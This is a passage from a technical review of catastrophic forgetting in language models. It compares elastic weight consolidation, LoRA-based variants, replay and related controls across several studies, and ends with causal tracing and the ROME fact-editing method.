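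None of the seven benchmarks tracks individual facts, so a stable average score can hide a good deal of forgetting. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly before training. If it then loses 50 of those answers and gains 50 others, its score is still 60 per cent, although it has forgotten one in twelve of the things it knew.

An earlier study, *The Effect of Masking Strategies on Knowledge Retention by Language Models* (2023), came closer to testing factual knowledge. It first trained a model on more text to add world knowledge, then fine-tuned it to answer questions without looking anything up. Adding EWC during fine-tuning raised accuracy, which suggests that plain fine-tuning had made some of the new knowledge unusable. However, this accuracy is also an average over many questions.

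### Would any restraint have worked?

The Gemma2 results don't show how much of the benefit came from choosing the right weights to protect and how much came from restraining all of them. Šliogeris and colleagues didn't compare EWC with any other continual-learning method, and they report only one learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each training step. Since training without the penalty did so much damage, smaller steps might have produced some of the same benefit, including the better Lithuanian scores.

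A control experiment could separate the two effects by keeping the total of the importance values fixed and changing only how they are distributed across the weights. One control would give every weight the average value, and another would randomly shuffle the original values among the weights. Shuffling is the stricter test of placement because, like EWC, it holds a few weights tightly and leaves most nearly free. Shuffling within each layer would test whether EWC picks the right weights there, while shuffling across the whole network would also test whether it picks the right layers.

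Keeping the total penalty fixed isn't quite enough, because an even penalty can restrict new learning more than an uneven one with the same total. The fairest comparison varies λ for each version and measures how much the model forgets when all versions have learned equally well. *FIRM* (2026), a method for merging updates that remove hazardous knowledge from a language model, has a similar problem. One of its tests replaced Fisher weights with uniform ones, but this also changed the size of the update and the number of parameters it affected, so the test can't isolate the value of the Fisher information.

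No study seems to have run the shuffled control for EWC in a language model. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*. They trained OLMo 2, an instruction-following model with 7 billion weights, on text in Igbo, a Nigerian language. They froze half of the columns in each weight matrix instead of adding a penalty. A column holds all the weights attached to one input. The choice of columns clearly mattered for English, where average task performance fell by 3.5 per cent when they froze the columns with the highest Fisher values and by 13.5 per cent when they froze the same number at random. The two versions learned Igbo about equally well, with reading comprehension scores of 39.9 and 40.1 per cent.

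Another result from the same experiments is less encouraging for EWC. Yamaguchi and colleagues used a different importance score, based on the size of each weight and its input, to compare freezing whole columns with freezing the most important weights individually. The original model scored 67.5 per cent on a test of following precise instructions. After training, it scored 67.0 with important columns frozen, 56.4 with random columns frozen, and 45.7 with the most important individual weights frozen. Freezing some weights in a column while others change can apparently disrupt what the column computes. EWC also treats weights individually, so it may have the same problem, although its graded penalty doesn't freeze any weight completely.

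In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025) ran the even-penalty control directly. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics problems with LoRA and measured forgetting on three benchmarks of common sense and science. One version used a diagonal Fisher penalty on the entries of the two LoRA matrices, and another gave every entry the same importance. For each version, they chose one λ that favoured old skills and one that favoured new learning. The table gives averages over three runs.

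| Penalty | Old skills (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9 | 24.8 |
| Fisher, favouring new learning | 63.5 | 25.3 |
| Even, favouring new learning | 63.3 | 24.8 |
| Fisher, favouring old skills | 64.9 | 24.0 |
| Even, favouring old skills | 65.7 | 18.4 |

At the milder settings the two penalties did equally well, within the variation between runs. At the stronger settings the even penalty preserved slightly more but lost 6.4 points in mathematics, compared with 0.8 for the Fisher penalty. Sliwa and colleagues report that the Fisher penalty also has the better trade-off over most of the range of λ. Replacing the diagonal approximation with K-FAC did not improve results further.

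Part of the difference may come from how LoRA is initialised. One of its two matrices starts at zero, so small changes to the other don't affect the output, and that other matrix's Fisher values should be zero at that point. The Fisher penalty would then leave one matrix free, while the even penalty restrains both. Shuffling the Fisher values within the penalised matrix would show how much the differences between individual weights contribute.

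Smaller training steps are another way to restrain all the weights evenly. *TiC-LM* (2025) trained models on 114 monthly collections of web pages, from 2013 to 2024, and compared several ways to limit forgetting. The table shows the results for a model with 3 billion weights, measured as the extra loss per token compared with a model trained on all the months together, so lower is better.

| Method | Older months | Current month | Unchanged Wikipedia facts |
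|---|---|---|---|
| Same learning rate cycle each month | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.026 |
| Peak learning rate lowered over time | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.010 |
| EWC | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.016 |
| Half of each month's data from earlier months | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.017 |

The last column, which focuses on proper nouns, averages the results for months before the model's latest data. EWC reduced forgetting of older web pages about as much as a falling learning rate did, but it interfered more with new learning and helped less with the unchanged facts. With half the training budget, EWC was better on new learning, with an extra loss of 0.032 for the current month against 0.040 for the falling learning rate, and forgetting was again similar. Replay reduced forgetting of older web pages far more than either method.

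These controls suggest that the Fisher values help choose which weights to restrain, as the even-penalty control on BERT also indicated. They help mainly when the restraint is strong enough to interfere with new learning. The Gemma2 experiment preserved mathematics at such strengths, so choosing the right weights probably contributed, but its results don't show how much.

### EWC for low-rank updates

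Zheng and colleagues reduce EWC's memory cost by applying it to LoRA, with importance values for the full change BA that the two matrices produce. Their penalty is

(λ/2) Σᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼ ((BA)ᵢⱼ)²

where Fᵢⱼ is the importance of the weight in row i and column j of the full matrix.

Separate importance values for the two matrices can miss much of the change to a weight. Suppose each matrix is a single number, so the change to the weight is the product ba, with a = 1 and b = 0 at the start, and let the gradient for the weight be 1. Since b is zero, changing a has no effect, so a's separate importance is 0, while b's is 1. If training then moves them to a = 3 and b = 1, the weight has changed by 3, and with λ = 1 the penalty on the full change is ½ × 3² = 4.5. The separate penalties add up to only ½ × 1² = 0.5, because the change in a is multiplied by an importance of 0.

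Training proceeds one task at a time:

1. Freeze the current weights and start a new pair of LoRA matrices whose product is zero.
2. Train the pair on the new task, with the penalty on their product.
3. Compute the gradients for the full weight matrix on the new task's data, and square them to get its Fisher values.
4. Multiply the accumulated Fisher values by 0.9 and add the new ones.
5. Add the product BA to the frozen weights, then discard the task's data.

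Storage doesn't grow with the number of tasks, because each pair merges into the model. Training an image model this way took almost the same time as LoRA without a penalty, but needed about 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 18.

Most of the evidence comes from that image model, which learned four image collections, each split into a sequence of tasks. With λ set to 10⁷ for all four, final accuracy rose by 3.7 to 19.9 percentage points over unregularised LoRA, about 9 on average. More than half of the total gain came from ImageNet-A, where accuracy rose from 40.0 to 59.9 per cent on photographs that other image models often misclassify.

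In the language tests, T5-large and Llama-3.2-1B learned to classify news articles, product reviews, encyclopaedia entries and questions, in three different orders. The tests compared EWC with O-LoRA, which keeps the updates for different tasks in separate directions, and on Llama also with TreeLoRA, which groups tasks with similar gradients. On T5-large, EWC averaged 76.4 per cent and O-LoRA 75.0. On Llama, EWC averaged 63.1, TreeLoRA 60.3 and O-LoRA 60.0. The tests did not include unregularised LoRA, so they can't show how much the penalty itself added. Classifying texts by topic or opinion is again a broad skill that many examples share.

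Zheng and colleagues also tried an even penalty, on CIFAR-100 only. Final accuracy was 83.0 per cent, the same as with no penalty, because the model retained more but learned less. Fixed Fisher values, computed before the model had learned any of the tasks, did only slightly better. Recomputing them after each task produced the large improvement, so most of the gain over the even penalty depended on measuring importance after the model had learned what it was meant to keep. The Gemma2 experiment met this condition without recomputation, because the model already had the skills that MMLU tests and was trained for only one further round.

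### The best case for EWC

These results most strongly support using EWC to preserve broad skills when a developer no longer has the original training data. A small and loosely matched set of examples can be enough to estimate parameter importance. Sliwa and colleagues used a single batch from each of their three benchmarks. Forgetting still fell on all three when they took importance values from only the science benchmark or only one of the two common-sense benchmarks. The Gemma2 results fit this pattern, since penalties based on multiple-choice questions also preserved the model's ability to solve written mathematics problems.

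This is likely because many questions depend on the same weights, which is also why small samples work for image tasks. Developers can get this benefit without locating where any fact is stored.

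## One hundred sets of facts in sequence: a case where the penalty fails

Separate facts are a harder test for EWC than the broad skills in the Gemma2 benchmarks, because protecting the weights behind one answer may do little to preserve another. In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, Zheyuan Zhang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a language model with about 4 billion weights, on 100 sets of questions and answers in turn, keeping no examples from earlier sets. The model then had to answer questions from all 100 sets without being told which set each came from.

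The experiment used three datasets. One contains 10,000 random pairs, each linking a six-character key to a four-character value, so the model's earlier training can't help. Another contains 10,000 questions about invented things, such as fictional lighthouses and their keepers, which a second language model wrote. The last contains 5,000 questions from ten public collections, excluding any that the model got right in five attempts before this training. The model went through each set ten times, and the tests repeated the training questions word for word, so they measure recall of a trained answer, not whether the model can use the fact in another sentence.

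The main measure is final retention, the average accuracy over all the sets after the last one:

final retention = (1/100) Σⱼ M₁₀₀,ⱼ

where M₁₀₀,ⱼ is the accuracy on set j after training on set 100. A model that remembered the last set perfectly and nothing else would score 1 per cent.

### What each method retained

All the methods used LoRA. Some runs kept one pair of LoRA matrices throughout. Others used merged LoRA, which adds the finished update to the model's own weights after each set and starts a new pair. The EWC runs used online EWC, which applies a single penalty centred on the latest weights and accumulates importance values from set to set, much as Huszár recommended.

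For replay, the previous model generated 300 texts before each new set of facts, starting from a single special token. The new model then trained to match the previous model's output probabilities on those texts. Self-distillation also matched output probabilities, but on the new questions. The table gives final retention in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Random symbols | Invented facts | Real facts | Average |
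|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Online EWC | 1.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Synaptic intelligence (SI) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Merged LoRA | 1.7 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Self-distillation | 3.3 | 2.8 | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| Replay | 4.2 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 8.1 |
| Replay and merged LoRA | 16.6 | 32.4 | 48.2 | 32.4 |
| SI, replay and merged LoRA | 15.7 | 41.2 | 54.8 | 37.2 |
| SI, self-distillation, replay and merged LoRA | 18.5 | 41.8 | 44.3 | 34.9 |

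After plain fine-tuning, the model remembered little more than the last set. EWC made no difference on random symbols. It roughly tripled retention on the other two datasets, but most of that gain came from recent sets, so the penalty delayed forgetting by a few sets. On real facts, accuracy on the last ten sets was 35.7 per cent with EWC and 12.9 per cent without it. The averages for all 100 sets and for the last 50 imply that accuracy on the first 50 was about 0.4 per cent.

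Zhang and colleagues call the combination in the last row their best method because it alone ranked in the top three on every dataset. The combination without self-distillation has a higher average, but individual runs varied enough to make that ranking uncertain. Even with the strongest combinations, the model kept losing old answers as training continued. On real facts, accuracy halved after 44 further sets with the most durable combination, compared with two for plain fine-tuning.

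To separate the contributions, they tested all 16 combinations of SI, self-distillation, replay and merged LoRA, and averaged each method's effect over the eight combinations of the other three. Replay added 9.5 points on symbols, 18.5 on invented facts and 19.3 on real ones. Merged LoRA added 5.9, 14.9 and 20.5. SI added 0.3, 5.8 and 6.3, though the 0.3 is too small to distinguish from chance. They did not include EWC in this analysis, so the SI results are the only evidence on how a weight penalty combines with other methods.

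On invented facts, SI alone raised retention by only 0.4 points over plain fine-tuning, but adding it to replay raised the score from 7.5 to 15.5 per cent. A penalty too weak to preserve the old answers may still slow the drift enough for replay to restore some of them.

### What might explain the poor EWC result

Missing examples can't explain why the penalty failed, because every fact contributed to the importance values. Each Fisher estimate could use up to 1,000 texts, and no set had more than 100.

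Those values may still carry little information about the answers. The loss covered the question as well as the answer. A model that has learned 100 random keys can't predict which one comes next, but it can predict the answer with near certainty once it has seen the key. Since the estimate was an empirical Fisher, the confident answers would contribute tiny gradients and the unpredictable keys large ones. Much of the protection on the symbol data therefore probably went to weights that predict questions.

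The penalty also grew as training went on. Online EWC rescaled each set's Fisher values to the same average size and added them without decay, so the average importance before the hundredth set was 99 times that before the second. A single λ had to work for both, and Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 in every EWC run, while they tried four settings for replay and two for self-distillation. The penalty was strong enough to hinder new learning on two datasets. Immediately after training on a set, accuracy with EWC was 86.0 per cent on symbols and 89.2 per cent on invented facts, compared with 97.4 and 96.0 per cent with plain fine-tuning. On real facts it was 99.0 per cent with EWC, so a stronger penalty might have retained more there.

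EWC penalized changes only to the entries of the LoRA matrices, which limits what the result can show about EWC on a model's full weights. With a single pair of rank-32 LoRA matrices for each weight matrix, all 100 sets have to share one rank-32 change to that weight matrix, leaving little room to store new facts without disturbing old ones. With merged LoRA, each set adds its own rank-32 change, so the total can reach a much higher rank, which may partly explain why merging helped so much. EWC on the full weights isn't limited to rank-32 changes either.

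The importance values also did not cover anything the model knew before the first set. Zhang and colleagues tested their leading combinations on four benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge, and found that the methods that kept the new facts best did not preserve broad skills. The model averaged 69.4 per cent before training on the new facts and about 13 per cent after training on either natural-language dataset with merged LoRA.

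### Why importance values lose their meaning when LoRA is reset

Combining a weight penalty with merged LoRA creates a separate problem. SI and EWC store a reference value and an importance value for each entry of the LoRA matrices A and B. When the update merges into the model, a new pair of matrices replaces the old one, with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The code then applied each value stored for an old matrix to the entry at the same row and column of the new one.

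Suppose a single weight starts at 5 and the first task ends with a = 2 and b = 1. The update is ba = 2, so the merged weight is 7. The new pair starts at, say, a = 0.5 and b = 0, which leaves the weight at 7, the value the first task needs. But the penalty still pulls a towards 2 and b towards 1. If they reached those values, the pair would add another 2 and move the weight to 9, which would damage the first task that the penalty was meant to preserve.

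Updating the reference values would not be enough, because the importance values also depend on the old matrices. Zhang and colleagues give the rule for converting importance values when one set of coordinates maps smoothly onto another:

H_new = Jᵀ H_old J

where H holds the importance values and J describes how small changes in the new coordinates alter the old ones. Even if H_old is diagonal, H_new usually isn't, so one number per entry can't represent it. The version of EWC by Zheng and colleagues avoids the conversion, because it attaches importance to the entries of the full weight matrix, which stay in place when an update merges. Nobody appears to have tried it on a long sequence of facts.

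Averaged over the combinations, SI raised retention on random symbols by 3.4 points when the model kept one pair of LoRA matrices, but lowered it by 2.7 points when the pair was reset. On the other two datasets, SI raised retention by about 6 points in both cases. Zhang and colleagues suggest that arbitrary symbol pairs share less structure, so restricting changes to the wrong parameters does more harm.

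SI still helped after a reset, which is odd if its importance values had become meaningless. Part of the gain may come from restraining entries in general rather than from restraining the right ones. The values also retain some information, because an entry's position still identifies its layer and which of that layer's inputs or outputs it connects to. A control with shuffled importance values would separate these explanations.

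The reset may also affect the EWC figure for symbols. One appendix attributes that run's poor learning to merged LoRA, but the run has the label used for runs that kept a single pair. If the appendix is right, the 1.0 per cent reflects the mismatch as well as any weakness in EWC.

### Does a penalty change where training ends?

In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) conclude more broadly that penalties such as EWC change only how fast a model forgets facts, while replay changes what it remembers after training. If so, better importance values or a better λ would not fix EWC.

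Their argument uses a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. The prompt consists of subject tokens and relation tokens, and the model must supply the object as a single token. Its score for a possible object o is

score(o) = Σₛ zₛ yₒ,ₛ

where the sum runs over the tokens s in the prompt, zₛ is the attention that token s receives, and yₒ,ₛ is a learned number for how strongly s supports o. After "the Space Needle is in the city of", for example, the entry linking "Needle" to "Seattle" should be high. The table of y values plays the part that MLP layers play in larger models. Wang and colleagues assume that attention changes much more slowly than this table, so they hold z fixed while they follow y.

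Let u_new be the value of an entry that gives the best predictions on the new text, and let e = y − u_new be the distance still to go. Near u_new, and leaving out the noise from random sampling, each step of plain training gives

e ← (1 − ηh) e

where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the new loss for this entry. The distance shrinks towards zero wherever the entry started. What the model learned in its original training affects only the starting point, so the theory predicts that plain training eventually erases it.

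With a penalty of strength k and an importance value w, the step becomes

e ← (1 − ηh − ηkw) e + ηkw (u_old − u_new)

where u_old is the entry's value before the new training. This is a one-entry version of their equation. The last term has the sign that follows from their gradient, whereas the published equation has a minus there.

The equation doesn't by itself support the conclusion. Training ends when a step no longer changes e, which happens at

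e = (kw / (h + kw)) (u_old − u_new)

The entry therefore stops short of u_new by a fraction kw/(h + kw) of the distance between its old value and u_new. If kw is nine times h, the entry moves only 10 per cent of the way to u_new, like the well-protected weight in the earlier two-weight example.

Other analyses of quadratic losses also find that the final solution depends on the penalty strength. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* gives the exact change for many weights at once as −(H + βD)⁻¹g, where g and H are the slope and Hessian of the new loss, D holds the importance values and β is the penalty strength. *Provable Continual Learning via Sketched Jacobian Approximations* (2021) finds that, in a linear model, changing λ moves the solution between those for the old and new tasks, and that some λ gives the best possible classifier for both together. *Towards Eliminating Catastrophic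 Forgetting in the Curriculum Learning of Math Reasoning Tasks* (2026) proves for a sequence of quadratic losses that any λ up to 1 reduces forgetting and that λ = 1 can remove it. Reducing forgetting this way usually makes learning new tasks slower or incomplete, a trade-off that *Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2023) derives for linear regression.

Wang and colleagues recognise that k can trade old knowledge against new, but their conclusion depends on a further assumption. They argue that the old knowledge attached to a token survives only if the smallest importance value among all its entries, one for each possible object, is substantial. They say the smallest value won't be substantial when a model learns many facts, but they base this on research into how much knowledge a given number of weights can hold rather than on measured importance values.

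### When the assumption holds

If kw is negligible, as assumed, EWC has no effect on a single weight, because the penalty changes neither the weight's end point nor how fast it reaches it. EWC can slow forgetting without changing the end point only if there are at least two weights, one protected and one not.

Suppose an old answer and a new one both depend on the sum a + b. Both weights start at 0, which suits the old answer, and the new task has the loss ½(a + b − 1)². Working out the minimum gives these end points:

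| Penalty | a | b | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Very strong on a, none on b | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| kw = 9 on both | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

When the penalty covers only a, the sum still reaches 1 and the old answer is lost, though at about half the speed because only b can move freely. Wang and colleagues describe this behaviour. When both weights have the right importance value, the sum stops at 0.18 and the model keeps most of the old answer. The theoretical result therefore concerns importance values that miss some of the weights an answer depends on. It does not show that a quadratic penalty must fail when the values are adequate.

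Such gaps are to be expected in a language model. In the one-layer model, the true Fisher value for the entry linking token s to object o, on a given prompt, is zₛ²pₒ(1 − pₒ), where pₒ is the old model's probability for o. Entries for objects to which the old model gave very low probability therefore have almost no importance. Since probabilities sum to 1, the smallest value in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is at most zₛ²/50,000. Yet raising the score of an unlikely object is enough to displace the right answer. If the score for "Seattle" is 10 and the score for "Rome" rises from 0 to 12, "Rome" becomes the model's answer even though no entry linked to "Seattle" has changed.

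A large enough k can still protect any entry with a non-zero importance value, but it would hold the more important entries much more tightly than they need. The same trade-off arises when facts are spread over different numbers of weights. The problem is worse with the empirical Fisher, which gives an unlikely object an importance of zₛ²pₒ² when the recorded answer is something else. With pₒ = 10⁻⁵ and k = 10⁸, the penalty term kw is only 0.01zₛ².

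Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data*, found a similar contrast between kinds of loss. They studied linear classifiers learning a series of tasks, all of which a single classifier could solve. Penalties weighted by Fisher information prevent forgetting in linear regression but don't always prevent it in this kind of classification. Linear regression has a quadratic loss, so its curvature is the same at any distance from the old solution. In classification, the curvature changes with the model's confidence, as it does when a language model predicts the next token. Their proofs cover the limit as the penalty strength approaches zero, so they don't rule out success with a strong penalty.

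In the one-layer model, training changes the entries for token s only when s occurs in the new text. If "Needle" never appears there, its link to "Seattle" doesn't change, although links from the relation tokens may. The prediction of complete forgetting therefore applies only to tokens that old and new facts share. In a deeper transformer, different tokens also share MLP and attention weights, and the one-layer analysis doesn't cover that source of forgetting.

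### Synthetic biographies

Wang and colleagues tested their predictions on larger models with invented biographies, each giving a person's birthday, birthplace, university, field of study and employer. They trained Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, with about 160 million and 500 million weights, on biographies of 100,000 people and then of 20,000 new ones. Before training on the new people, the models predicted the first token of an answer correctly about 95 per cent of the time on sentences they had not seen.

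The table shows the results with EWC in the second stage, as the percentage of first tokens that were correct for the old people and the percentage of full answers that were correct for the new people.

| Penalty strength k | Pythia, old people | Pythia, new people | Qwen, old people | Qwen, new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1 | 68.5 | 25.2 | 65.2 |
| 10⁶ | 9.0 | 39.5 | 23.2 | 39.7 |
| 10⁷ | 9.1 | 9.7 | 12.6 | 18.6 |
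| 10⁸ | 8.7 | 11.8 | 13.2 | 10.0 |

EWC did not preserve the old facts at any strength, and in Qwen the two strongest penalties made the forgetting worse. The penalty clearly had an effect, since it sharply reduced the number of complete answers about new people. In terms of the earlier example, it seems to have limited changes to weights that the complete answers needed, while other weights could still change and damage the old facts. The description of this experiment doesn't mention LoRA, so the penalty presumably acted on the full weights.

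These results don't test the claim about end points. Wang and colleagues stopped each run once the first token was right for at least 90 per cent of the new answers, so the table compares runs after similar progress on the new first tokens, not after training has settled. This may be the more useful comparison for a developer, and EWC does badly on it. Their plots show that EWC slows forgetting early in training, and that a stronger penalty slows it more. A direct test of the theory would be to train each model until it stopped changing and then check whether the old answers depended on k.

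### Why replay does better

EWC replaces the old loss with a quadratic approximation computed once at the old weights. Replay computes the old loss on a sample of old text at every step, using the current weights. It needs no curvature estimate or diagonal approximation, and the sampled loss rises as soon as an unlikely object begins to displace the right one. In the one-layer model, replay changes u_new itself, because the best predictions now depend on a mixture of old and new text.

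For Qwen2.5-0.5B, with replayed text making up a fifth of the training mixture, the results in per cent were:

| Replayed text | Old people, first token | Old people, full answer | New people, full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2 | 5.1 | 65.2 |
| One stored biography for every old person | 94.9 | 78.6 | 81.6 |
| Two stored biographies for half of them | 82.8 | 59.2 | 81.4 |
| Texts generated from a special token | 65.8 | 40.7 | 71.1 |
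| Texts generated from snippets of the new data | 68.3 | 47.3 | 71.6 |

The last row shows the method Wang and colleagues propose, which prompts the old model with the parts of the new text that receive the most attention. Neither kind of generated text worked as well as stored biographies. The gap between the two kinds was much larger in the smaller Pythia model, where generation from a special token preserved only 20.5 per cent of the old first tokens and generation from snippets preserved 49.8 per cent. On a published set of real facts, replay with snippets raised Qwen's accuracy on old facts by only about 3 points. How well replay works depends on the texts it uses, and the large gains come from experiments in which those texts closely resemble the test.

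Replay also seems to protect facts that it leaves out. If the half of the previously learned people whose biographies were stored scored about 95 per cent on first tokens, as in the run that covered everyone, the other half must have scored about 71 per cent to give the average of 82.8. Without replay, accuracy was 25.2 per cent. Replaying some people's biographies therefore preserved most of the answers about others, who shared only a format and perhaps parts of a name with them. The old answers must depend heavily on something the facts have in common. Replay can maintain this without a record of where any single fact is stored.

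## Causal tracing and the editing method built on it

Much research nevertheless assumes that a model's facts can be traced to particular places, largely because of *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022). They argued that the middle MLP layers of a GPT model recall facts about a subject while processing the last token of its name. Their evidence came from a measurement called causal tracing and an editing method called ROME. If they are right about most facts, a developer could check EWC's importance values against a known location, or just protect those layers.

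### Three runs of one prompt

Causal tracing measures how much one internal state contributes to a model's answer by running the model on the same prompt three times. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) illustrate it in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of".

1. **Clean run.** The model processes the prompt normally while the experimenter records every internal state. "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923.
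2. **Noised run.** The experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens before the first layer. The model still receives "is in the city of" intact, but it has lost most of the information about which building the prompt concerns. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. **Restored run.** The experimenter adds the same noise but replaces one state, at one token and one layer, with its value from the clean run. The rest of the computation continues from there.

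The effect of the restored state is

effect = p_restored(Seattle) − p_noised(Seattle)

For example, if restoring a state raised the probability to 0.6, its effect would be 0.599, out of a total drop of 0.922. Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a grid of effects. A large effect means the state carries enough information about the subject for the rest of the model to recover the answer.

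Meng and colleagues used Gaussian noise with three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors, and averaged over ten random draws. Much weaker noise barely lowered the probability of the right answer, so there was little for a restored state to recover.

### What the traces showed

Their main experiment used GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights, and 1,000 facts that the model could complete. The probability of the right answer averaged 27.0 per cent in the clean run and 8.5 per cent in the noised run. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of restoration recovered on average.

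| What the experimenter restored | Token | Layer | Points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One whole state | Last of the subject | 15 | 8.7 |
| Ten adjacent MLP outputs | Last of the subject | Centred on 17 | 6.6 |
| Ten adjacent attention outputs | Last of the subject | Highest value | 1.6 |
| Ten adjacent attention outputs | Last of the prompt | Centred on 32 | 8.0 |

The late effect at the end of the prompt was unsurprising, because the model makes its prediction from that position. The new finding was an early site at the end of the subject's name, where MLP layers contributed about four times as much as attention.

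A further test supported the role of the MLP layers. Meng and colleagues restored a state at the last subject token but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their noised values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then had almost no effect, so those states depended on later MLP layers to produce the answer. States in higher layers kept most of their effect, presumably because they already included the MLP layers' contribution. Freezing attention instead produced no such contrast between lower and higher layers.

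Individual facts differ widely from the averages. When Meng and colleagues chose the best window of ten MLP layers separately for each prompt, the probability recovered to 23.6 per cent on average, compared with 15.0 per cent for the best fixed position. Part of that gap comes from selection, since picking the highest of many noisy results inflates the score. But some prompts clearly depart from the usual pattern. The decisive token was "Windows" in "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric".

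Causal tracing also found the early MLP site in four other models, which range from 334 million to 20 billion weights. In the two largest, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first layers mattered more than in GPT-2 XL.

From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP layers add properties of the subject to the vector at its last token, and that attention in higher layers later copies the accumulated information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If so, knowing the usual range of layers wouldn't show which one holds the Space Needle's location.

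### An MLP matrix as a store of keys and values

Geva and colleagues (2020) describe each neuron in an MLP layer as having its own key and value. Meng and colleagues instead treat the layer's whole second matrix, W, as the store. It takes a vector k, which contains the coefficients of all the neurons, and outputs Wk. For a fact about the Space Needle, the key is k at the last token of the name, and the value is the resulting Wk.

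In GPT-2 XL, a key has 6,400 entries and a value has 1,600, so W contains about 10 million weights. All the facts in the layer share them. If the columns of K are the keys and the columns of V are the corresponding values, a good store satisfies

WK ≈ V

Facts in such a store share weights. Every column of W with a non-zero coefficient contributes to a fact's value, and the same column contributes to the values of many other facts.

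ROME (rank-one model editing) uses this description to change one fact. For example, to make the model output Paris as the Space Needle's location, it first finds a key k∗ and a new value v∗.

The key is the layer's vector of coefficients at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over short random texts that end with the name. The value is an output vector, found by optimisation, that makes "Paris" likely when the layer produces it at that token. A second term in the optimisation objective discourages changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes it as a tower. The weights stay fixed during this search.

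The remaining problem is to find a new matrix Ŵ that maps k∗ to v∗ while disturbing the old pairs as little as possible:

minimise ½‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk∗ = v∗

Assume that the original W was already the best least-squares fit to the old pairs, so that WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. With a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers for the constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ

Let C = KKᵀ, the uncentred covariance of the keys up to scale. Subtracting the equation for W gives (Ŵ − W)C = Λk∗ᵀ, and therefore

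Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ

The constraint then fixes Λ:

Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

The numerator is the difference between the value the layer should produce and the one it produces now. The update is the product of a column and a row, so it has rank one, but it can change every weight in the matrix.

Since nobody can list all the old keys, Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 key vectors computed on Wikipedia text. Multiplying by C⁻¹ steers the change away from directions that ordinary text uses heavily. Suppose a layer has one output and keys with two entries, with

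C = [[9, 0], [0, 1]]

and let the new key be (1, 1), for which the output must rise by 1. The formula changes the two weights by 0.1 and 0.9. This adds 9 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² = 0.9 to the squared error on the old keys. Changing both weights by 0.5 would produce the same new output but add 2.5.

ROME therefore contains a quadratic penalty much like EWC's, but it keeps the joint terms between a layer's inputs. Up to scale, C is the matrix A in K-FAC. ROME lacks K-FAC's other matrix, which measures how strongly the answers depend on each output of the layer. Its penalty also protects one matrix's behavior on typical inputs rather than any specific old fact.

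The derivation assumes that the weights solve this least-squares problem. Training does not guarantee this, because a language model is trained to predict text, not to solve that problem. The description's usefulness depends on how well the edits work.

### How well the edits work

Meng and colleagues built a dataset called CounterFact, with 21,919 false statements to insert, such as one that moves Liberty Island to Scotland. They tested three properties of each edit: whether the model preferred the new object to the old one on the edited prompt, whether it also did so on paraphrases, and whether it still preferred the true object for similar subjects. Results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, in per cent, were:

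| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one MLP layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same, with limited weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND, a trained editing network | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only method here that scored well on all three. In a test of 2,000 edits on GPT-J, it scored 99.9, 99.1 and 78.9 per cent. The measure is lenient, because the new object only has to be more likely than the old one. On paraphrases in GPT-2 XL, the new object's probability was higher than the old one's by 62.7 percentage points on average, compared with 97.9 on the edited prompt.

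The edits also affected the model's open-ended text. After the Liberty Island edit, GPT-2 XL placed Loch Lomond nearby, combining the new location with information about Scotland it had learned before the edit. Fifteen volunteers judged text generated after ROME edits to be more consistent with the inserted facts than text generated after limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

Meng and colleagues' edits worked only in the direction they were made. A model edited to complete "The Space Needle is in" with a new city may still list the Space Needle as a landmark in Seattle. Changing both answers takes two edits, so even one simple relationship can depend on separate associations that each need protection.

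Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. Edits generalised best at the last subject token and layer 18, near the centre of the MLP effect in the causal traces. They took this agreement to confirm that the MLP layers store the facts, but Hase and colleagues found that it disappears when one compares individual facts.

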